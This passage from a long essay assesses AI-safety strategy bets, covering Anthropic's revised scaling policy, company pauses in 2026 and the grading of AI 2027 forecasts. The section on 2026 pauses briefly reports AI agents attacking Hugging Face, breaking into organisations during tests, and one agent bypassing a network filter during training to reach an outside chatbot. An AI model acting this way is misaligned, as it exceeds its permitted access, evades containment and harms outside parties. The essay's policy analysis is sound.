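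The security argument is the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on guessing how competitors would react. It is also an argument against having made the promise. Habryka recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic's staff that they could not secure their models against states, since attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades. He also recalls telling them that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He says they told him to defer to the company's head of security. He thinks the promise also misled people outside the company, including some who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI and assumed that Anthropic could stop China from stealing it.

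### Had Anthropic promised?

The old policy always allowed Anthropic to change it. According to Karnofsky, it also always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary from April 2026, quotes this clause from the policy's second version. If another company was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", but would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may pass the threshold first. Karnofsky calls this a normal revision of a first attempt, and says he would have expected a new kind of policy to change almost beyond recognition.

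In 2023 a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

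Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been explaining where the lines were, and had never claimed that they would not move. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison fits how people used the word "commitment". But a privacy policy protects the person who relies on it, whereas Anthropic argued that keeping its promise would have made everyone less safe.

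Karnofsky conceded that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise, but he had seen few specific accounts of people who relied on it. Others gave examples, including Ruben Bloom, who recalled Anthropic employees justifying their work in 2022 by saying the company would not push the limits of what AI could do. When Anthropic did so anyway, the RSP became the reason not to worry.

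Almost nobody argued that Anthropic should now pause just because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to remove it, but he wanted the company held to account for breaking a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* takes the same position, and credits Anthropic for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced it to.

The main harm is that a company's promise to stop at some future threshold now deserves less weight, especially if the company itself decides whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic had more employees who believed in such commitments than any of its rivals, yet it kept this one for only about 29 months.

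The laws that grew out of RSPs do not fill this gap, because they leave much of the judgement to companies. A reader cited two of them when asking Karnofsky why he thought no regulation required a pause. The European code of practice allows companies to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and California makes them follow their own safety frameworks. A company that follows a framework with no pause in it complies with the Californian law.

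### What Karnofsky and Habryka took from it

The longest argument under Karnofsky's post was about what the whole field should learn. Habryka argued there that around 2023, people in AI safety could either tell governments that AI was already moving too fast and ask for rules to slow it down at once, or ask for conditional promises that would take effect later. He thought most of the field's resources went into the conditional promises, which he considered a huge waste, and he concluded that "If-then commitments are dead."

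Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He agreed that political will had fallen far short of his hopes and that some of the original aims of RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought the lack of political will counted even more heavily against the people who had demanded an immediate pause, since they had made no progress. He also thought a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because the models were not yet dangerous. A pause then would have removed almost no catastrophic risk, and researchers would have lost the chance to learn from better models. He would have preferred a pause at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one.

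Habryka replied that he had meant legal liability for harm, taxes on chips, limits on building data centres and compulsory audits, each of which would slow AI a little and make the next restriction easier. He had never thought a sudden pause in 2023 was feasible. Above all, he wanted people to tell politicians plainly that AI might kill everyone. In his experience, almost every policymaker who thought seriously about this concluded that nobody should build superintelligence.

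In his view, the ideal time to stop would have been when AI reached about the abilities he now expected in early 2027. Two years earlier, he would have expected those abilities to be more than three years away. Since nobody could arrange a worldwide pause within a year, he now favoured stopping as soon as possible. So even in this dispute, shorter timelines were part of the reason for his position.

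Karnofsky objected that Habryka was comparing one narrow proposal with a whole family of measures. He suggested two fairer comparisons. First, he said, important parts of the RSP idea had entered California's SB 53 and the European code, while laws openly meant to slow AI had made no progress. Second, among broad approaches, he said that testing for dangerous abilities and responding to them had changed companies' behavior far more than attempts to slow the companies down.

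Karnofsky has the stronger case on the laws. SB 1047, the California bill that came closest to what Habryka wanted, was vetoed, while its milder successor passed. But only the RSP's duties to test, plan and report became law. No law includes the pause, which was why many people supported RSPs, and Anthropic's own policy keeps it only in narrow circumstances. Habryka's alternative never received comparable effort, so its small results are weak evidence about what it could have achieved.

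The two also disagreed about how much effort the field had put into RSPs. Habryka first suggested that most serious safety work had served RSPs, then lowered his estimate for Anthropic to 15–20% of its safety work. He estimated that around 60% of the wider field's talent and money had moved towards evaluations and conditional commitments. A member of METR's staff replied that only two or three of its employees had left full-time technical safety jobs to join, and another reader answered with a list of fourteen people who had been around the field for years. Both can be right, because people who had never held a safety job might otherwise have taken one elsewhere.

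Evaluations made more difference than promises did. Karnofsky pointed out that evals came before if-then commitments and are useful without them. People who have never read an RSP learn from METR's time horizons and its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Much of the 60% paid for tests that people still use. If all of that money had gone to promises, Habryka's charge of waste would be hard to answer.

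One participant who had disagreed with Habryka in 2023 wrote that Habryka's view of RSPs had aged better than their own. Hubinger also advised people to expect less from RSPs, because his case for them had always depended on RSPs becoming regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

### The pauses of 2026

Within seven months of that exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company suspended one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After finding that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security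 efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The next pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and use involving tools for its most capable models. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

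Incidents triggered these pauses, rather than thresholds the companies had set in advance. The closest case to an if-then pause began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its own framework, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and two days later it began to release the model with its most dangerous abilities restricted. The threshold did lead to safeguards, as ASL-3 had at Anthropic, but it held the model back for weeks at most. The pause also came less than a month after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so even here an incident may have made the company more cautious.

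The calls to slow down followed the same events. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic had made the same distinction in February between what it would do alone and what required others.

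OpenAI paused alone and its main rival called for everybody to slow down, which weakens Karnofsky's claim that a company pausing alone would only look deluded. But Karnofsky was describing the climate in February, and had written that a pause might become a good idea in other circumstances. People could see from the public break-ins that something had gone wrong without having to interpret a benchmark, and years of testing for biological weapons had not produced that kind of evidence.

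Companies would probably have paused after such incidents without any RSP, just as a chemical firm shuts a plant after a leak. METR's original idea was for companies to pause before harm occurred, and an incident comes too late for that. Incidents can serve as warnings only if the first ones are small enough to survive, as these were.

The next test may come from Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research. Version 3.0 sets it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In November, METR estimated a doubled pace at Anthropic, which looks close to the threshold. But METR used a later baseline, measured only well-defined tasks and gave a wide range. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the threshold has or hasn't been met, just as it could about biology in 2025.

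In the same month, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. If METR's finding prompted that decision, it is a better example of a pause based on evidence than anything the original RSP produced. The appendix on competitors did not obviously require the delay, since OpenAI was close. In April, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had promised that its author would publicly admit error if Anthropic paused for an extended period to its own real detriment, though six weeks is probably too short to qualify.

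## Rules for the next shift, tested on the eight cases

Anthropic's pause pledge and the frameworks that copied it are the most recent of the eight bets. Here are short answers to the four questions for each bet.

| Bet | Was the forecast right? | Did the action follow from it? | Did the action work? | What would have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute's plan to build AGI | No | Yes | No, though it drew people to the alignment problem | Similar ideas spread later, through Bostrom |
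| Secrecy at MIRI and OpenAI | In the right direction | Partly | MIRI's research failed; OpenAI kept GPT-2 back for some months | Probably little extra harm |
| Open Philanthropy's 2050 median | Probably too late | Loosely | Unclear | Perhaps much the same grants |
| Alignment research on existing methods | Yes | Partly | Mostly, on today's models | Companies adopt RLHF a little later |
| RLHF and the AI race | Yes on methods, no on its own schedule | Partly | RLHF worked, but its planned successors came late | The race starts days to months later |
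| Superalignment | About right, or slightly early | Yes | No, the team lasted ten months | Similar research, somewhat later |
| AI laws and institutions | Too vague to score, but progress was fast | The urgency did, most policies didn't | Reporting duties, no power to stop a release | Europe legislates anyway |
| Company pause promises | Right about speed, wrong about time to prepare | Mostly | Better safeguards, no pause at the threshold | Companies still pause after incidents |

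A wrong forecast was the main problem for the Singularity Institute, and perhaps for Open Philanthropy. The other groups mostly had other problems. MIRI was right that early AGI had become more likely, but it could not find a replacement for gradient descent. OpenAI's superalignment team lost its leaders and never got its computing power. Campaigners for AI laws lost their executive order because of an election. More accurate forecasts would not have prevented any of this, but they might have helped Anthropic see in 2023 that it would reach its security threshold before it could meet the standard.

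Timelines also affected decisions less than the arguments about them suggest. Short timelines made MIRI hire faster and made campaigners impatient, but had much less influence on which research MIRI chose or which laws campaigners wanted.

The attempts that fell short more often needed somebody else to give something up, such as computing power promised to another team or the freedom to release a model. Christiano's team could build RLHF, and OpenAI could hold back GPT-2, without anyone outside the company agreeing. The institute expected AGI far too early and Cotra probably expected transformative AI too late, so assuming that experts' timelines are too long would have improved Cotra's forecast but made the institute's worse.

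### Which dates to act on

The most likely date is not always the best one to prepare for. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, distinguishes how likely a date is from its leverage, meaning how much a given strategy would achieve if that date turned out to be right. A strategist should multiply the two. Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

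Part of the usual case for acting on the early date is Christiano's 2016 argument that each person's work counts for more when few others have had time to help. The risk of an AI takeover would also be higher if AI came early. AI safety researchers know the companies that would build it in 2027, and many of them work there. Others add that it is easier to predict how AI will work in two years than in twenty, and that someone who prepared for 2027 can change plans in 2028, while someone who prepared for 2045 cannot get the lost years back if AI comes sooner.

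Longer timelines give money, researchers and knowledge time to accumulate. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold. Governments would have longer to notice the danger, and AI would probably advance more slowly once it began to automate research, giving institutions time to respond. But each contribution would make less difference because more people would be working on the problem. Some strategies only make sense with years to spare, such as recruiting school pupils or backing candidates for state office who might later reach Congress.

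Forethought's less familiar point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two of its researchers estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding four things:

- a tiny group seizing power;
- some other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic;
- a world run by people whose values are not good enough;
- a failure to reflect on those values or to reconcile them.

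| AI automates AI research by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The researchers' estimates for 2027 differ about fivefold, mainly because one gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values will have power and the other gives 16%. But only the ratios between dates matter for choosing one. Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by one estimate and 54% more by the other. Both researchers rated 2045 lower, mainly because they think China is more likely to lead by then. The first researcher's published probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which narrows the gap but does not change the order. They warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

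Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points if the date is 2027 and by one point if it is 2035. On the first set of figures, the work is worth 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 for 2027 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 for 2035, so the researcher should prepare for 2027 unless 2035 is more than about 1.6 times as likely. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 a 40% chance should prepare for 2035.

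Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start work now should probably focus on early dates. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a slower transition might let them hire AI systems as researchers. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should plan for even later dates.

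All this was written in January 2026, before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic. That estimate makes 2027 more likely but provides little evidence about how useful any particular work would be then. In the example above, a researcher who now thinks the two dates equally likely should switch to 2027, but a funder who could achieve only slightly more in 2027 than in 2035 should not.

### Planning for more than one date

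The obvious way to handle this uncertainty is to plan for a range of dates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after the METR report, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He calls a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and equally bad if it depends on everything happening in 2027 with no fallback.

The Singularity Institute broke this rule. Its 2010 deadline ruled out every slow option, including ones that might have produced results by now. Open Philanthropy roughly followed the rule by making a mixture of grants, and the 2050 median did less harm than it might have.

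Christiano is the counterexample. In 2016 he gave AGI from existing methods only "more than 10%", yet he worked on almost nothing else, and his work has had more practical use than any of the other research bets. It was reasonable for him to concentrate because others were covering different possibilities. So the rule suits a funder or a whole field better than a single researcher, who will usually do more by becoming good at one thing. The rule also matters more when everyone in a field has read the same forecast and is about to make the same move.

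A related rule is to prefer steps that would be useful across several possible AGI dates. Tests for dangerous abilities are the best example, since they have outlasted the pause promises they were partly meant to support. Forethought similarly argues that research aimed at short timelines also trains people who can move to other problems if AGI comes later.

But people are poor judges of which steps will be useful under several dates. MIRI expected its mathematics to be, and Anthropic's pause pledge was supposed to suit any date, but neither has worked out that way. A step is more likely to be useful under several dates if somebody can already use it under one of them. Requiring this would have excluded MIRI's theory in 2015, but it would also exclude basic research whose uses appear late, so the test suits most of a budget better than all of it.

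### Deciding in advance when to stop

A group can also decide in advance when it will review a bet and what result would make it stop. OpenAI did something like this with the staged release of GPT-2. The superalignment plan had a deadline and a definition of success, but no yearly schedule for the promised computing power. When the team broke up, outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had already broken its promise or was only on course to break it.

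The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, has tried to review its forecasts every quarter. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The next review came out late, in August, because the group was busy with other publications, and METR's report prompted an unscheduled one in November. A review date is therefore best treated as the latest time to reconsider. The group's forecasts had also moved later during 2025, so anybody who rebuilt their strategy after each update would have reversed direction within about a year.

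Two cases count against the rule. MIRI announced no condition for abandoning its secret research, but its leaders abandoned it after less than four years, as honestly as any rule could have required. Anthropic wrote its stopping condition in advance, then rewrote it when it became burdensome. Writing a condition down helps people who want to be honest with themselves, but it does much less to bind an organisation that can edit the document.

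### Political openings close, and sometimes reopen

Campaigners who planned around the political climate of 2023 lost a lot when it changed. Europe's binding law outlasted the American executive order, so while politicians are listening, it makes sense to start with the measures that are hardest to repeal.

But an opening can come back. Trump signed the White House accord less than two years after he abolished the reporting duty. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that by late November senators were calling for action on AI and the country had a national policy on screening nucleic acids, the genetic material someone could use to build a dangerous virus. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing the frontier a week later, listing five things he thinks AI legislation should include.

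When a second chance came, people who had kept their proposals ready were better placed to use it than people who had given up. Outside audits, for example, came back a year after California dropped them. But incidents created much of the new opening, and nobody could have controlled when they happened. A campaign that expects a second chance should also ask what would have to go wrong to create one.

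### Forecasts that outsiders can check

The remaining rule is to publish enough detail for other people to find the mistakes. Outsiders could find and correct the errors in Cotra's model because it was public, but they still cannot tell why MIRI's secret research failed. The drawback of publishing was that people kept quoting Cotra's 2050 median after she had moved it to 2040. A forecaster who changes a well-known number has to work about as hard to publicize the new one as the original.

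The same issue exists today. Naam says it was irresponsible of Anthropic to make METR redact its most compelling evidence. He could calculate his own, much lower estimates of what AI can do because OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates. For tasks of four to eight hours, those rates rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI argues that governments should require every AI laboratory to report such figures.

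AI 2027 is this field's best example of a checkable forecast. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional leading company, and included specific numbers. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but working through one detailed scenario is valuable even if that scenario is unlikely. The scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

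In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The method is to write down a detailed forecast, compare it with events, and then speed up or slow down the rest of it. Overall, the group judged that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
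| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

A forecast can look much better when graded on the level reached than on the rate of progress. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review, credits a model with 82% on the software test by late September 2025 and calls the forecast remarkably close. But the score had started at 72%, and the AI Futures Project had expected it to rise 13 points by mid-2025. It rose 2.5, less than a fifth of that.

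Combining the predictions involves similar choices. The group averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but the group preferred the lower range because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. It also disclosed an error in one of its original graphs. AI's time horizon for coding was growing at 0.66 times the predicted speed when measured against the graph, and at 1.04 times when measured against a typical run of the underlying model.

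In August, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with about 75% as the headline figure. At that rate the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The rise from 65% is partly due to a change in which predictions were graded, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where it had done badly, and some older ones about computing power. It said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, though it suspected that it had picked a poor survey to measure this. It also admitted that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the scenario had predicted.

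No full grading has appeared since August, but in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reassessed one important measure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI's contribution to the speed-up, previously one of the scenario's weakest measures, is five months ahead of the scenario. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they all now expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave even odds of that by the end of 2028.

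Naam's verdict that the scenario overstates real task lengths more than a hundredfold may be compatible with this. Naam measures how long a task AI can finish alone inside a company, while Lifland and colleagues measure how much AI speeds up research as a whole. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so if real task lengths doubled every four months, they would take over two years to catch up. But AI could speed up research a good deal by doing thousands of short tasks. If it does, the scenario may be right about the acceleration and wrong about how it happens.

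One benefit of publishing numbers is that it makes this argument possible. When the blog Second Thoughts questioned the 65% figure, one of the forecasters replied that a low score for AI's effect on research came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point, not from slow growth since. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* contrasts this with Anthropic's own forecast. It gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but says that clearer definitions and predictions for the years before 2027 would have been better. It gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

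Even AI 2027 can be only partly checked. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned like a benchmark result, at least until something goes wrong. Since August, the AI 2027 group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption is sensible for anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work this year. If AI misses the 2027 date after further pauses, the forecasters and their critics will disagree about who was right.

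### How far eight cases can go

Eight cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If six of eight independent forecasts had held up, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The cases are also far from independent. Two of them concern the same research on human feedback. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, supervised Christiano's first experiments at OpenAI, and ran Anthropic when it adopted and later dropped its pause pledge. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI and then made grants at Open Philanthropy. A mistake shared by this circle could appear in several cases and look like a general truth about forecasting.

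People also remember these bets because they were large or caused arguments. A group that trained twenty researchers because it expected AGI in the 2030s would not have caused years of argument online, so the sample probably contains too many dramatic failures and too few quiet successes.

There is no record of the bets that nobody made. Someone may have decided in 2003 not to start a doctorate because they expected AGI by 2010, and a donor may have decided in 2021 not to give because AGI in 2050 seemed too far off. Those choices may have done more harm than any in the table.
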